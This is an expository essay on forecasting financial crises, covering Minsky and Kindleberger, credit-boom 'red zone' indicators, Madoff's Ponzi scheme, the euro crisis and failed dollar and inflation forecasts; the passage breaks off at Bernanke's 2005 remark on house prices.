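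The argument also assumes that people will name a single price at which they would take either side of a bet, but many won't. A careful investor may be willing to buy the crisis contract below \$2, unwilling to sell it below \$15, and prefer not to trade in between, especially if the person offering the bet might know more. Daniel Ellsberg described a related pattern in 1961. When people can win a prize by drawing a ball of a given colour, many prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with an unknown mixture, whether the winning colour is red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn is consistent with both choices. Theorists disagree about whether this preference is a mistake or reasonable caution.

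Most real decisions reveal even less than a bet would about how likely someone thinks a crisis is. Suppose that a rule for banks costs \$1 billion a year and would prevent a crisis that costs \$50 billion. A regulator who weighs only those sums will adopt the rule if she thinks the annual probability of the crisis is above 2%, so her decision to adopt it doesn't show whether she thinks the probability is 3% or 30%. To defend the decision, she needs evidence that the true probability is above 2%, but she doesn't need to know how far above.

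## The case that new crises repeat an old pattern

Past crises could provide that evidence if the crisis she fears is less new than it looks. Several economists who study financial history think this is usually true of crises, and that people who see no precedent have drawn the comparison too narrowly. No crisis before 2007 had started with losses on securities built from American subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit records), but many had started when a debt-financed rise in property prices ended.

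A description of past crises is of little use to forecasters if it also fits most periods of prosperity, because anyone relying on it would issue warnings almost all the time. Charles Kindleberger and Hyman Minsky, who supplied the best-known description, showed that it fits many crises but hardly tried to count the booms that ended harmlessly. Economists have since counted those booms using large historical data sets.

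### From boom to panic

In *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, Kindleberger (1978) described a sequence of events that he found in crises over several centuries. It starts with a *displacement*, an outside event large enough to change where people expect to make profits, such as a war, a harvest, an invention or the removal of financial controls. *Anatomy of a Typical Crisis*, a chapter from a later edition, gives the spread of cars, electricity and telephones as the displacement behind the American boom of the 1920s.

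People borrow to take advantage of the new opportunities, and banks lend more. The extra investment raises incomes and profits, which encourages further investment. Loan losses fall, so lenders relax their terms. Borrowers can look safer even as they take on more debt. Suppose an investor borrows \$80 to buy a property for \$100. If its price rises to \$150 and she borrows another \$20 against it, her debt falls from 80% to 67% of the property's value. But a return to the original price would now wipe out her equity.

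In the next stage, which Minsky called euphoria, people buy mainly because they expect to resell at a higher price, and newcomers join in after seeing their friends get rich. Eventually some early buyers take their profits and prices level off. A period of *distress* follows, in which many people realise there could be a rush for cash. The failure of a bank or the exposure of a fraud may then start the rush. Lenders stop accepting the asset as collateral, and the panic continues until prices are low enough to attract buyers, the authorities close the market, or a central bank convinces people that cash will be available.

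The lending boom to Mexico, Brazil, Argentina and other developing countries in the 1970s shows how much borrowers can depend on new loans. Their foreign debt grew from \$125 billion in 1972 to \$800 billion in 1982, or about 20% a year, while the interest rate averaged about 8%. A country that owed \$100 could therefore borrow another \$20, pay \$8 in interest and have \$12 left over. No country had trouble paying as long as this went on. When the banks stopped making new loans, most of these countries effectively defaulted.

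In Japan, slower growth in lending was enough to bring property prices down. In early 1990 the new governor of the Bank of Japan told banks to limit the growth of their property loans. When that growth fell from 30% a year to 5 or 6%, some investors could no longer borrow the money to pay interest on their existing loans, so they sold property and prices began to fall.

Kindleberger complains that the banks that lent to Latin America never asked where the borrowers would get the cash to pay interest if new loans stopped. The same question is worth asking about any boom, including one in an asset that nobody has financed with debt before.

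The book is much less useful for estimating a probability. Kindleberger acknowledges many upswings don't lead to a panic, but a reader can't work out how many because he collected crises rather than booms. He also defines a bubble as a long rise in price that then implodes, so nobody can be certain a boom is a bubble until it has ended. The later edition describes itself as a study in history, not forecasting.

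Some people have nevertheless used the approach to forecast. LSE's *Q and A with Robert McCauley on Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (2023) credits Kindleberger with identifying the lending mania in 1978, four years before Mexico and Brazil nearly defaulted. Robert Aliber, who took over the book, identified the American and Icelandic bubbles between 2004 and 2006. Fama's complaint about commentators applies to these successes too. Early warnings are also hard to use. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, publicly worried about irrational exuberance in December 1996, when the Dow Jones index of American shares was at about 6,400, and the index later passed 11,000.

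### Why calm makes lending more dangerous

Minsky, an American economist, tried to explain why lending becomes dangerous in the first place. Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, sorts borrowers by how their income compares with the payments they owe:

- *Hedge* borrowers can pay both the interest and the principal out of income.
- *Speculative* borrowers can pay the interest but not the principal, so they have to take out new loans when the old ones fall due.
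- *Ponzi* borrowers can't even pay the interest, so they have to borrow more or sell something.

Ponzi finance is named after Carlos Ponzi, who ran a fraud in Boston in the early 1920s, but it need not be fraudulent. A developer, for example, may borrow to pay interest because a building earns no rent until it is finished.

Three hypothetical investors each own a building that brings in \$8 million a year. One of them, the hedge investor, repays \$2.5 million of principal every year, while the other two pay only interest until their loans fall due.

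| Investor | Debt | Payments per year at 6% interest | Payments per year at 9% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | \$50 million | \$5.5 million | \$7 million |
| Speculative | \$100 million | \$6 million | \$9 million |
| Ponzi | \$150 million | \$9 million | \$13.5 million |

If interest rates rise from 6% to 9%, the hedge investor can still pay. The speculative investor becomes a Ponzi investor, and the original Ponzi investor's annual shortfall grows from \$1 million to \$5.5 million. If the last two try to sell their buildings, prices fall and other owners look less creditworthy. Minsky had this case in mind when he warned about central banks raising rates to fight inflation after a long boom.

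Minsky condensed his theory into two claims. The first is that an economy is stable under some mixtures of these three kinds of finance and unstable under others. The second is that long periods of prosperity move it from a stable mixture to an unstable one. He calls these claims theorems but doesn't prove them in the 1992 paper. The second is plausible because people who borrowed heavily do best in good years, while cautious lenders lose business to bolder ones.

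Under Laplace's rule, every quiet year lowers the estimated probability of a crisis, but if Minsky is right, a quiet year can raise it, depending on what borrowers and lenders did that year. Minsky doesn't say how quickly the mixture changes, however. His theory is compatible with a crisis after ten quiet years or sixty, so it can't supply a probability without further evidence.

Minsky also gives a reason why so many crises look unprecedented. He describes bankers as merchants of debt who profit by inventing new things to sell. If he is right, most booms should involve some unfamiliar financial product, and its novelty is a poor reason to ignore earlier crises.

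Kindleberger's version of the model starts with an outside shock, but Minsky wrote in 1992 that his theory doesn't need one. If Minsky is right, a forecaster may be able to see that almost anything could start a crisis, even without being able to guess what will.

Critics of the model have long argued that the world has changed too much for it to apply. The economist Alvin Hansen thought that theories of speculation and excessive bank credit had fitted the early, commercial phase of capitalism but no longer did once industrial investment became more important during the nineteenth century. Kindleberger replied to a similar objection, that every crisis is unique, with the line "Details proliferate; structure abides." The debt crises of the 1980s and the Japanese crash are good evidence against Hansen, but weaker evidence that the structure is always the same, because Kindleberger's categories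 are loose enough to fit many different events.

### Eight centuries of data

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff made the historical case with data in *This Time Is Different* (2009), which covers government defaults, banking crises, currency crashes and inflation in 66 countries over eight centuries. The title refers to a belief they find before one crisis after another, that the old rules no longer apply because of better policy, cleverer finance or new technology. They argue that crises repeatedly follow a build-up of debt that looks safe only while lenders remain confident.

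They had already applied this method to the United States in January 2008, eight months before Lehman failed, comparing its economy with those of rich countries before 18 banking crises since the Second World War. American house prices had risen more than the average for those countries, and the United States was borrowing more from abroad. Neither comparison depended on how mortgage securities worked.

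A year later they calculated what usually happens after a severe crisis, which amounts to a conditional forecast. On average, inflation-adjusted house prices had fallen by 35%, unemployment had risen by 7 percentage points and output had fallen by about 9%. In the United States, inflation-adjusted house prices then fell by about a third, unemployment rose by 5 to 6 points and output fell by about 4%. The averages from past crises were very close for house prices and reasonably close for unemployment, but they greatly overstated the fall in output.

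The eight centuries of records are weaker evidence about banks, because the early part mainly covers government defaults, and Reinhart and Rogoff's list of banking crises starts in 1800. Like Kindleberger's book, the comparison with 18 crises shows what countries looked like before a crisis, but not how often similar countries avoided one.

The gap can make a large difference. Suppose that a property boom came before 80% of crises and also before 20% of the years in which no crisis started. If a crisis starts in 4% of all years, the probability of one after a boom is

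$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.04}{0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.96} \approx 14\%.$$

A boom would then be present before most crises, but most booms would not lead to one.

### A run without depositors

Gary Gorton, whose study of nineteenth-century panics is discussed above, argues that the panic of 2007 was also a bank run, even though few people queued outside banks. The "depositors" were firms and funds that lent through *repo*. In a repo, a borrower sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back at a slightly higher price, often the next day. The lender holds the bond as collateral and can withdraw its money by not renewing the deal.

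Lenders can also withdraw part of their funding by demanding a *haircut*, which means lending less than the bond is worth. With no haircut, an investment bank can finance \$100 of bonds entirely with borrowed money. If lenders start demanding a 20% haircut, it can borrow only \$80 and has to find the other \$20 or sell bonds. The effect is the same as if depositors had withdrawn a fifth of their money. In *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (2012), Gorton and Andrew Metrick found that the average haircut on the private securities they tracked rose from about zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008.

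Gorton thinks these markets grew because large investors wanted something like a bank account. Deposit insurance covered only \$100,000 at the time, far too little for a fund that needed to keep \$500 million safe overnight, so such funds took bonds as security instead.

Later research challenged Gorton and Metrick's account of repo. Arvind Krishnamurthy, Stefan Nagel and Dmitry Orlov, in *Sizing Up Repo* (2014), found that money-market funds and securities lenders had financed relatively few private mortgage-related securities through repo. Asset-backed commercial paper fell by far more than this repo funding did. Adam Copeland, Antoine Martin and Michael Walker found that haircuts hardly moved in another large part of the repo market. Gorton and Metrick therefore probably overstated how much of the run took place through repo. But commercial paper is also short-term debt, so the comparison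 with older bank runs still holds.

Gorton doesn't conclude that anyone could have predicted the panic. Greenwood and colleagues quote him as writing that "crises are sudden, unpredictable events". That is compatible with his account of repo, in which he identifies a weakness but not when a panic would occur.

### Credit growth as a warning

To find out how often booms end badly, researchers need records of years without crises as well as years with them. Schularick and Taylor assembled such records for 14 countries from 1870 to 2008 in *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (2009; final version 2012). They combined many countries over a long period because a single country's modern history contains only a few crises.

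Their main regression estimates the probability $p_{it}$ that a crisis starts in country $i$ in year $t$ from the growth of bank loans in the five years before:

$$\log\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}} = a_i + b_1 g_{i,t-1} + b_2 g_{i,t-2} + \dots + b_5 g_{i,t-5}.$$

Here $g$ is inflation-adjusted loan growth, and $a_i$ allows some countries to have more crises than others. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the estimated probability between 0 and 1.

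They measured accuracy by pairing a year in which a crisis started with a year in which none did, and checking how often the model gave the crisis year the higher probability. A coin toss would be right half the time and a perfect model every time. Their model was right about 72% of the time. Credit growth clearly helps predict crises, but a model with this accuracy makes many mistakes.

Greenwood's team repeated the exercise with more countries and a different list of crises, and got nearly the same result. They describe the effect as modest. In their data, when the ratio of private debt to GDP has grown unusually fast over three years, by two standard deviations, the probability of a crisis in the next three years rises by only about 11 percentage points.

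The long record also contains fewer separate cases than its length suggests. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2011), in *Financial Crises, Credit Booms, and External Imbalances*, found that credit growth tended to be high before global financial crises, which supports the pattern, though they identified just five such episodes in 140 years.

The theory linking credit booms to crises is much older than the data. In the middle of the nineteenth century, the British banker Lord Overstone described trade as passing from confidence through excitement and overtrading to convulsion. Because the theory predates the 2008 crisis, hindsight is less of a worry than it would be for a new theory.

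### The red zone

Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and Sørensen suspected that credit growth and crises were much more strongly related than a straight-line relationship showed. They thought fast credit growth might be fairly harmless unless asset prices were also soaring, because the combination suggests that lenders have become too willing to lend. They tested this on data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016, using Baron, Verner and Xiong's list of crises.

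They say that a country is in the *red zone* when credit growth over the past three years is in the top fifth of all the observations and the rise in asset prices is in the top third. They define it separately for businesses and households:

- The **business red zone** requires business debt to have grown by more than about 9 percentage points of GDP in three years, and share prices to have risen by more than about 30% after inflation.
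- The **household red zone** requires household debt to have grown by more than 7.6 percentage points of GDP, and house prices to have risen by more than about 13.5% after inflation.

The next table compares how often crises followed a red zone with how often they followed ordinary years, in which credit growth was in the middle fifth and price growth in the middle third.

| Crisis starts within | Business red zone | Ordinary years (business) | Household red zone | Ordinary years (household) |
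|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.3% | 4.5% | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 years | 26.7% | 6.8% | 26.3% | 3.3% |
| 3 years | 45.3% | 8.0% | 36.8% | 3.3% |
| 4 years | 48.0% | 10.2% | 41.2% | 6.7% |

Greenwood and colleagues summarise these results as a crisis probability of about 40% within three years, against roughly 7% in normal times. The 40% applies when business credit and share prices both rose very fast. The probability was 19% when credit grew very fast but share prices rose only moderately, and 11% when share prices soared but credit growth was moderate.

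The business and household red zones are largely separate warnings. Only 19 observations (a country in a particular year) were in both, among them Japan in the late 1980s and Spain and Iceland before 2008. A crisis followed within three years in 15 of those 19. The household red zone was a reliable signal in rich countries but gave almost no information about developing ones, for which the researchers had little data.

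The red zone missed 18 of the 50 crises in the sample. The other 32, or 64%, came within three years of a red zone of either kind. A looser "yellow zone", which requires credit growth in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds, came before 41 of the 50 crises, but only 20% of yellow-zone years were followed by a crisis within three years, compared with 36% of red-zone years. Seven of the nine crises that the yellow zone missed came soon after an earlier crisis, before credit or prices had had time to boom.

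Some crises spread from abroad. Germany was nowhere near the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the other countries in the sample were in it. When the researchers include the worldwide share of countries in the red zone, their estimated probability of a crisis in Germany rises to 37%, and Germany had one in 2008.

### How much a 40% chance says

Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that most red zones are not followed by a crisis within three years, and their indicator gives neither the date of a crisis nor its severity. The United States was in the household red zone every year from 2002 to 2006. Greenwood and colleagues date the American crisis to 2007, so the warnings of 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms and those of 2004 to 2006 count as correct. Someone who acted on the first warning would have waited five years for the crisis.

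The economy also shows little sign of trouble at first. No country's output fell by 2% or more in the year after a business red zone, but within four years it had done so in 40% of cases. After false alarms, growth over the next three years was close to normal, which suggests that most of these booms ended harmlessly.

The exact percentages are uncertain. If the 75 business red-zone observations were independent, the true three-year probability would probably lie between 34% and 57%. But they come in streaks and cluster in a few periods, mainly 1983 to 1989, 1997 to 1999 and 2004 to 2007. Greenwood's team adjusts for this, which nearly doubles the margin of error in one of their regressions. A similar adjustment here would widen the range to roughly 25% to 66%. Even the bottom of that range is more than three times the 7% for normal times. The estimates fall only modestly when the researchers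 set the cut-offs using data available at the time.

The result is good evidence for comparing a new case with a broad set of past ones. The indicator uses two numbers and leaves out what people were buying, which financial products they used and why they were optimistic. If those details mattered most, it should have failed. A forecaster who sees a country enter the red zone because of an entirely new kind of asset therefore has a reason to start from a crisis probability of about 40% rather than zero.

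Some booms are more dangerous than others, though. Richter, Schularick and Wachtel point out that some credit booms are a reasonable response to better economic prospects. Divya Kirti found that fast credit growth led to weak economic growth when lending standards had slipped, but not when they had held steady. Karsten Müller and Emil Verner, in *Credit Allocation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2024), sorted loans by industry and found that lending to households and to sectors such as construction and property tended to come before crises, while lending to manufacturers did not. The 40% is an average over all these cases. To justify a higher or lower figure for a particular boom, a forecaster has to know who is borrowing, on what terms, and how they would pay the interest if new lending stopped.

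## The case for forecasting from causes when there is no precedent

A forecaster can ask those questions about a borrower even if nobody has borrowed that way before. Some people conclude that forecasting doesn't always need past failures. An engineer who knows the strength of a beam can work out the load that will break it, even if no beam of that design has ever broken. Similarly, they argue, an observer who knows what an institution owes, what it owns and who can demand payment can sometimes see that it will fail. An institution may have gone years without failing only because it hasn't yet come under enough strain.

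This view is very strong when the conclusion follows from arithmetic alone. It gets weaker with every assumption about how people will behave.

### A fund that pays everyone who asks

Imagine a fund that promises 20% a year and earns nothing. A customer deposits \$100 and leaves it there. After $t$ years the fund owes her

$$100 \times 1.2^t,$$

which is \$619 after 10 years and \$3,834 after 20. The fund still has only the original \$100, so it could pay 16% of its debt after 10 years and less than 3% after 20. Minsky's Ponzi borrowers at least own something that might rise in value, but this fund doesn't.

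The fund can still pay everyone who asks, as long as few people do. If customers withdraw 10% of their recorded balances at the end of each year and nobody new joins, the fund pays every withdrawal in full until its cash runs out in the seventh year. At 5% the cash lasts until the tenth year, and at 2% until the fourteenth.

New customers only postpone the fund's collapse. Even if new deposits match withdrawals every year, the total debt grows by 20% a year, and so do the withdrawals. The fund needs six times as much new money each year after 10 years, and 38 times as much after 20 years.

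A customer who judges the fund by its payment record makes the same mistake as Taleb's turkey, which expects to be fed tomorrow because it has been fed every day so far. The payments show only how many customers have asked for their money, not whether the fund could repay the rest.

The arithmetic doesn't show when the fund will collapse, though, because that depends on withdrawals. It also helps only those who know that the fund earns nothing, and a fraudster hides that fact.

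### How Markopolos saw through Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a New York broker, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme until he confessed in December 2008. Harry Markopolos, who worked for a rival investment firm, had detected it from outside. According to WBUR's *Madoff Tipster Harry Markopolos Assails SEC* (2009), he told Congress that he needed about five minutes to see that Madoff was a fraud and had been warning the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, since 2000. Knab reproduces his fullest submission, dated 7 November 2005, in which he called the world's largest hedge fund a fraud.

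Madoff claimed to buy shares in large American companies and protect them with options that would pay him if the market fell. Markopolos, who put the fund's size at \$30 billion in an email to the SEC, pointed out that too few of these options existed to protect that much money. Madoff would have had to find people willing to sell him \$30 billion of insurance, and their trades would have been visible in the market. Markopolos could therefore conclude that Madoff couldn't be investing as he claimed, without needing an earlier fraud for comparison.

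Markopolos's reasoning about options ruled out the innocent explanation, but it did not establish that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. Madoff might have been making real profits illegally, by trading ahead of his brokerage customers' orders. Markopolos considered this unlikely and, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Mr Madoff and his Ponzi fund*, rated a Ponzi scheme "Highly Likely". Precedent helped him choose between the two. As a fraud investigator, he knew that steady returns and secrecy had been typical of earlier frauds.

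Markopolos also proposed a test that could have proved him wrong. He offered to go to Madoff's office undercover, get the trading tickets and compare them with the official record of options trades, according to *Harry Markopolos*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry. In *Madoff, Markopolos and the SEC*, the finance professor Jayanth Varma found the 2005 submission extremely persuasive, but SEC staff wrote that the complaint contained no specific facts about the alleged scheme. In the email *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, Markopolos (2009) says he had submitted his case to the SEC's Boston office three times.

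The scheme failed when customers, alarmed by the financial crisis, asked for about \$7 billion that Madoff didn't have. Markopolos had been right for more than eight years without being able to say when the scheme would collapse.

### Governments that cannot issue their own currency

Critics of the euro could read its rules in a treaty, whereas Markopolos had to work out what Madoff was hiding. The Maastricht Treaty, which European governments agreed in December 1991, created a single central bank and left taxes and spending to national governments. Eleven countries fixed their exchange rates permanently in January 1999. No group of large, rich countries had ever shared a currency on these terms.

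Wynne Godley, a Cambridge economist, attacked the plan in *Maastricht and All That*, an essay for the *London Review of Books* in October 1992. He argued that a country that gives up the power to issue its own money has the status of "a local authority or colony". It can no longer devalue its currency, set its own interest rate or have its central bank finance its deficit. Within a country, a declining region automatically pays less tax and receives more in pensions and unemployment benefit, but the treaty created no central government to do this for Europe. A country in trouble could therefore decline until its people had to choose between poverty and emigration.

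Before Europe's monetary union began, Sala-i-Martin and Sachs estimated that when an American region's income falls by a dollar, it pays 34 cents less in federal taxes and receives 6 cents more in transfers. Bayoumi and Masson put the total at 28 cents. The planned union had no comparable system for offsetting a region's lost income.

Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, made a similar argument in *EMU and International Conflict* five years after Godley. He imagined a member country whose exports fall. With its own currency, the country would get a lower exchange rate and lower interest rates. In the union, the central bank would set policy for Europe as a whole, and a deficit limit of 3% of GDP would restrict what the government could spend to fight unemployment. Feldstein expected such countries to quarrel with the rest, and he thought the lack of any legitimate way to leave would make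 the quarrels worse.

The crisis came in 2010. Greece needed rescue loans that May, and Ireland and Portugal followed within a year. By 2012, investors had demanded about 7% on ten-year bonds from both Spain and Italy.

The economist Paul De Grauwe explained the mechanism in *The Governance of a Fragile Eurozone* (2011) by comparing Spain with the United Kingdom. Britain's government debt was about 89% of GDP and Spain's only 72%, yet investors charged Spain considerably more to borrow. De Grauwe argued that Spain paid more because, unlike Britain, it borrowed in a currency it couldn't issue.

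Investors who sell British bonds receive pounds. If they exchange these for dollars, the exchange rate falls, but the pounds stay in the British banking system with a new owner. If the government still can't find enough lenders, the Bank of England can create pounds and buy its bonds. Investors may fear inflation, but they have little reason to fear that Britain will run out of pounds. Investors who sell Spanish bonds can move their euros to Germany without any change in the exchange rate, and Spain can't order the European Central Bank to create more euros.

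Spain's lenders were therefore in much the same position as Diamond and Dybvig's depositors. To keep its debt steady relative to GDP, a government needs a surplus, before interest, of roughly

$$s = (r-g)\,d,$$

where $r$ is the interest rate on its debt, $g$ is the growth rate of GDP in money terms and $d$ is debt divided by GDP. With debt at 72% of GDP and growth at 2%, an interest rate of 4% requires a surplus of 1.4% of GDP. If frightened investors demand 7%, the required surplus rises to 3.6% once the government has refinanced all its debt. A government that could manage 1.4% might not manage 3.6%, in which case the investors' fear would prove justified.

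The end of the crisis is good evidence for this explanation. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and in September the bank announced that it could buy the bonds of troubled governments. Interest rates in Spain and Italy fell a long way, although the bank never bought a bond under that programme and both countries' debts kept growing. This would be hard to explain if investors had been worried only about the size of the debts. Greece, however, had debts so large that it would probably have defaulted in some form anyway.

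### What Godley and Feldstein got wrong

De Grauwe published his explanation after the crisis began. Godley and Feldstein had identified the missing powers much earlier, but neither predicted a run on government bonds. Godley expected a region to decline slowly because its industries couldn't compete.

Several of Feldstein's other predictions were less accurate. He saw a strong risk that the new central bank would allow higher inflation, but inflation stayed low. He thought the single monetary policy would most likely lead to large transfers from the European Union and a big increase in European taxes to pay for them, but the countries in trouble mainly got loans with strict conditions. He also expected a political union with its own military policy, and called a war within Europe "abhorrent but not impossible".

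Both men also missed how the boom would develop. According to the Swedish magazine Axess, interest rates in Spain dropped when it joined the euro, which set off a housing bubble, while German savings flowed into Spanish and Greek bonds. Spain's current account deficit, the gap between what a country spends abroad and what it earns there, reached 10% of GDP in 2008. Much of the borrowing was private, so the treaty's limits on government borrowing didn't apply to it. The Spanish government's debt was below 40% of GDP in 2007.

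The critics reasoned from precedent as well as from causes, since the euro's weaknesses had appeared before, though not in the same combination. Godley's comparison with a local authority was useful because people already knew that local authorities could run out of money, as New York City nearly did in 1975. Governments that borrowed in dollars, which they couldn't issue, had also defaulted many times.

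### How the warnings looked after ten quiet years

In *The euro* (2008), Lars Jonung, an adviser at the European Commission, and Eoin Drea surveyed about 190 publications from 1989 to 2002 in which American economists discussed the single currency. They wanted to know why so many of the economists had been so sceptical. The paper's full title comes from the economist Rudiger Dornbusch, who sorted the commentators into those who thought the euro couldn't happen, those who thought it a bad idea and those who thought it couldn't last.

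They put much of the blame on the theory of *optimum currency areas*, which the economist Robert Mundell introduced in 1961. According to this theory, countries are better suited to sharing a currency if economic shocks hit them in similar ways, or if workers and tax revenue move easily between them. Europe did worse than the United States on these tests. Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose had replied that a shared currency would increase trade between its members and make their economies more alike, so a country that failed the tests before joining might pass them afterwards.

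When the survey came out in January 2010 as *It Can't Happen, It's a Bad Idea, It Won't Last*, its abstract said that the euro had "thus far, gone much better" than many American economists had predicted. Greece needed its rescue four months later. That same month CEPR (2010), a Washington think tank, drew attention to the survey again, and readers could now take the sceptics' unchanged warnings as foresight.

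Some forecasts about the euro were plainly wrong. Jonung and Drea report that in 1992 Feldstein thought it highly improbable that Europe would begin the next century with a successful monetary union. In *Reflections on Americans' Views of the Euro Ex Ante* (2009), he insisted that he had never said the euro wouldn't come into existence. The two statements are compatible only if by "successful" he meant more than that the euro would exist. Charles Calomiris suggested in 1998 that the union would probably collapse, partly because of weak banks in Italy and Spain. Spain's banks did need a rescue in 2012, but the union survived.

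In January 2009 Feldstein answered the charge that ten good years had refuted him by saying that the decade had included no serious downturn and hadn't been much of a test. His answer is more convincing because he had written in 1997 that the conflicts would get worse whenever falling demand raised unemployment in a particular country. That was now happening in Spain, where unemployment was 12.8%, compared with 7.5% in Germany, and industrial production had fallen by 11% in a year. Feldstein expected the next few years to test the euro, which they did. He also thought that one or more countries might leave, but none has.

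### The dollar crash that didn't come

In the mid-2000s many economists expected a crisis for reasons that seemed just as solid. The United States had a current account deficit of about 6% of GDP, and foreigners, especially Asian central banks, were lending it the money. Supporters called this arrangement Bretton Woods 2, after the system of fixed exchange rates that lasted from the Second World War until the early 1970s. They thought it could continue for a decade or two.

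Roubini and Setser (2005) warned in *Will the Bretton Woods 2 Regime Unravel Soon?* of a hard landing in 2005 or 2006. Setser later summarised their reasoning in *A hard landing in 2006*, a post for the Council on Foreign Relations. They argued that foreign central banks might stop lending, in which case the dollar would fall, American interest rates would rise, the economy would slow and asset prices would tumble.

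Krugman (2007), in *Will there be a dollar crisis?*, argued that the dollar would at some point drop sharply. A gradual decline, if it was fast enough to keep America's foreign debt at plausible levels, would cost investors much more than they expected. For example, if the dollar has to fall by 5% a year and American bonds pay only 2 percentage points more than foreign ones, a foreign investor loses about 3% a year by holding American bonds instead. When investors noticed, they would sell. Krugman called this a "Wile E. Coyote moment", after the cartoon character who runs off a cliff and falls only when he looks down.

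Elwell (2008), in *Dollar Crisis*, reported that the dollar had fallen gradually, losing about 25% since early 2002, mostly at 2 to 5% a year. When the financial system broke down later in 2008, investors bought dollars and the currency rose sharply. *Almost dollar crisis 2007*, a Council on Foreign Relations post, quotes the verdict that Nouriel Roubini and others had seen a crisis coming but "very much erred in guessing the precipitating factor".

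Their argument began with a real accounting constraint, since a country that spends more abroad than it earns must borrow or sell assets. But this constraint is much looser than the one on a Ponzi scheme. If a country runs a deficit of $c$ every year, as a share of GDP, and its GDP grows at a rate $g$ in money terms, its foreign debt approaches a ceiling of

$$d^* = \frac{c(1+g)}{g}.$$

If a country runs a deficit of 6% of GDP and grows 5% a year, its debt will approach a ceiling of 126% of GDP. Starting from 20%, the debt would reach only 61% after ten years. A debt of 126% may be too much, but the country has plenty of time to reduce its deficit, and cutting it to 3% of GDP would halve the ceiling. The American deficit fell below 3% of GDP in 2014.

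The rest of the forecast depended on frightened investors fleeing the dollar. But many wanted safe American government bonds, and foreign banks needed dollars to repay their dollar debts. The United States also borrowed in a currency it could issue, so it wasn't exposed to the kind of run that later hit Spain.

Roubini and Setser deserve credit for giving dates. Setser later called a collapse possible in 2006, likely before 2008 and almost certain before 2010, as he recalls in *The end of Bretton Woods 2?*. He admitted that they had been wrong about 2006, but in *Wrong about 2006, right about 2007 or 2008* he suggested that the collapse might just take longer to arrive. A forecaster can always say this, so it is worth little unless he also sets a limit on the delay.

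### An inflation warning without a date

In November 2010 two dozen economists, investors and commentators signed *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*, asking the Federal Reserve to abandon its second large programme of *quantitative easing*, in which a central bank creates money to buy bonds and lower long-term interest rates. They warned that the purchases would "risk currency debasement and inflation" and doubted that the programme would increase employment. They did not say how much inflation they expected or when.

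The usual argument for expecting inflation starts from the equation

$$MV = PY,$$

where $M$ is the quantity of money, $P$ is the price level and $Y$ is the quantity of goods and services produced. $V$, the velocity of money, is the number of times each dollar is spent in a year. If $M$ doubles while $V$ and $Y$ stay the same, prices must double.

Over the next four years the Federal Reserve roughly doubled the money it had created, but consumer prices rose by only about 2% a year. The value of everything the economy produced, $PY$, grew by about a sixth, so $V$ must have fallen by about two-fifths. Banks were holding most of the new money at the Federal Reserve, which paid them interest on it. The equation always holds because economists calculate $V$ from the other three quantities. The inflation forecast came from the extra assumption that $V$ would stay roughly constant.

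The Bank of Japan had tried quantitative easing from 2001 to 2006 without causing significant inflation. Economists who set this precedent aside and relied on the mechanism left out the best evidence they had.

In Bloomberg News' *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014), none of the signatories who commented withdrew the 2010 letter's warning of inflation, although inflation was low and unemployment had fallen from 9.8% to 6.1%. James Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, said that the inflation had appeared on Wall Street instead of at the checkout. The historian Niall Ferguson pointed to the letter's use of the word "risk" and "the absence of a date". Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said that clever forecasters never give both a number and a date.

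Ferguson is right that low inflation doesn't disprove a warning about risk, but that also means nobody can tell whether the warning was any good. A signatory could even claim success because American inflation reached about 9% in 2022, though that followed a pandemic and a different set of policies. Calomiris signed the letter too, so anyone impressed by his remark about Spanish banks should also count the letter in his forecasting record.

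### Telling a sound mechanism from a plausible story

An accounting constraint makes a forecast reliable only if people have no easy way to avoid the predicted failure. One way to check is to list everything that could prevent that failure. A Ponzi scheme needs ever more new customers, and it can't keep finding them forever. By contrast, a country with a current account deficit can export more, spend less, let its currency slide gradually or go on borrowing for years. Spain had fewer options in 2012, but the European Central Bank could still rescue it, so even a forecaster who understood the mechanism perfectly would have had to guess what the bank would do.

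Each guess of this kind lowers the probability of the whole forecast, even though it makes the forecast sound better explained. Roubini and Setser's chain had five steps. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be $0.8^5$, about 33%.

When a forecast names a trigger, people can better judge what a quiet period means. Feldstein's trigger was a downturn that hit some euro members much harder than others, so the calm years before 2008 were weak evidence against him. If Spain and Greece had come through the next few years without conflict over policy, that would have been strong evidence against him. The letter to Bernanke named no trigger except the bond purchases. Those went ahead, so calm afterward was evidence against its warning.

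A forecaster should also state in advance what would prove the forecast wrong. Markopolos did this with the trading tickets. Roubini and Setser did it with their dates, so everyone could see that they were wrong about 2006. Godley gave no date or measurable threshold. His account of the euro's weakness was excellent, but someone reading it in 1999 couldn't have used it to tell whether the odds of a crisis within ten years were 10% or 60%.

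These examples can't show how often causal forecasts succeed, because people remember them for being strikingly right or embarrassingly wrong.

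## What was known before the crisis of 2008

The crisis of 2008 is a fairer test of whether crises can be foreseen, because the evidence includes people who were wrong and forgotten as well as a few who became famous for being right. Banks, rating agencies and officials wrote down what they expected from American housing before prices fell, and researchers have since studied those documents.

### A fall that had never happened

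In July 2005 a CNBC interviewer asked Ben Bernanke, then President Bush's chief economic adviser, for the worst case if house prices came down substantially across the country. Bernanke didn't accept the premise, saying, "We've never had a decline in house prices on a nationwide basis." He expected prices to rise more slowly or perhaps level off.

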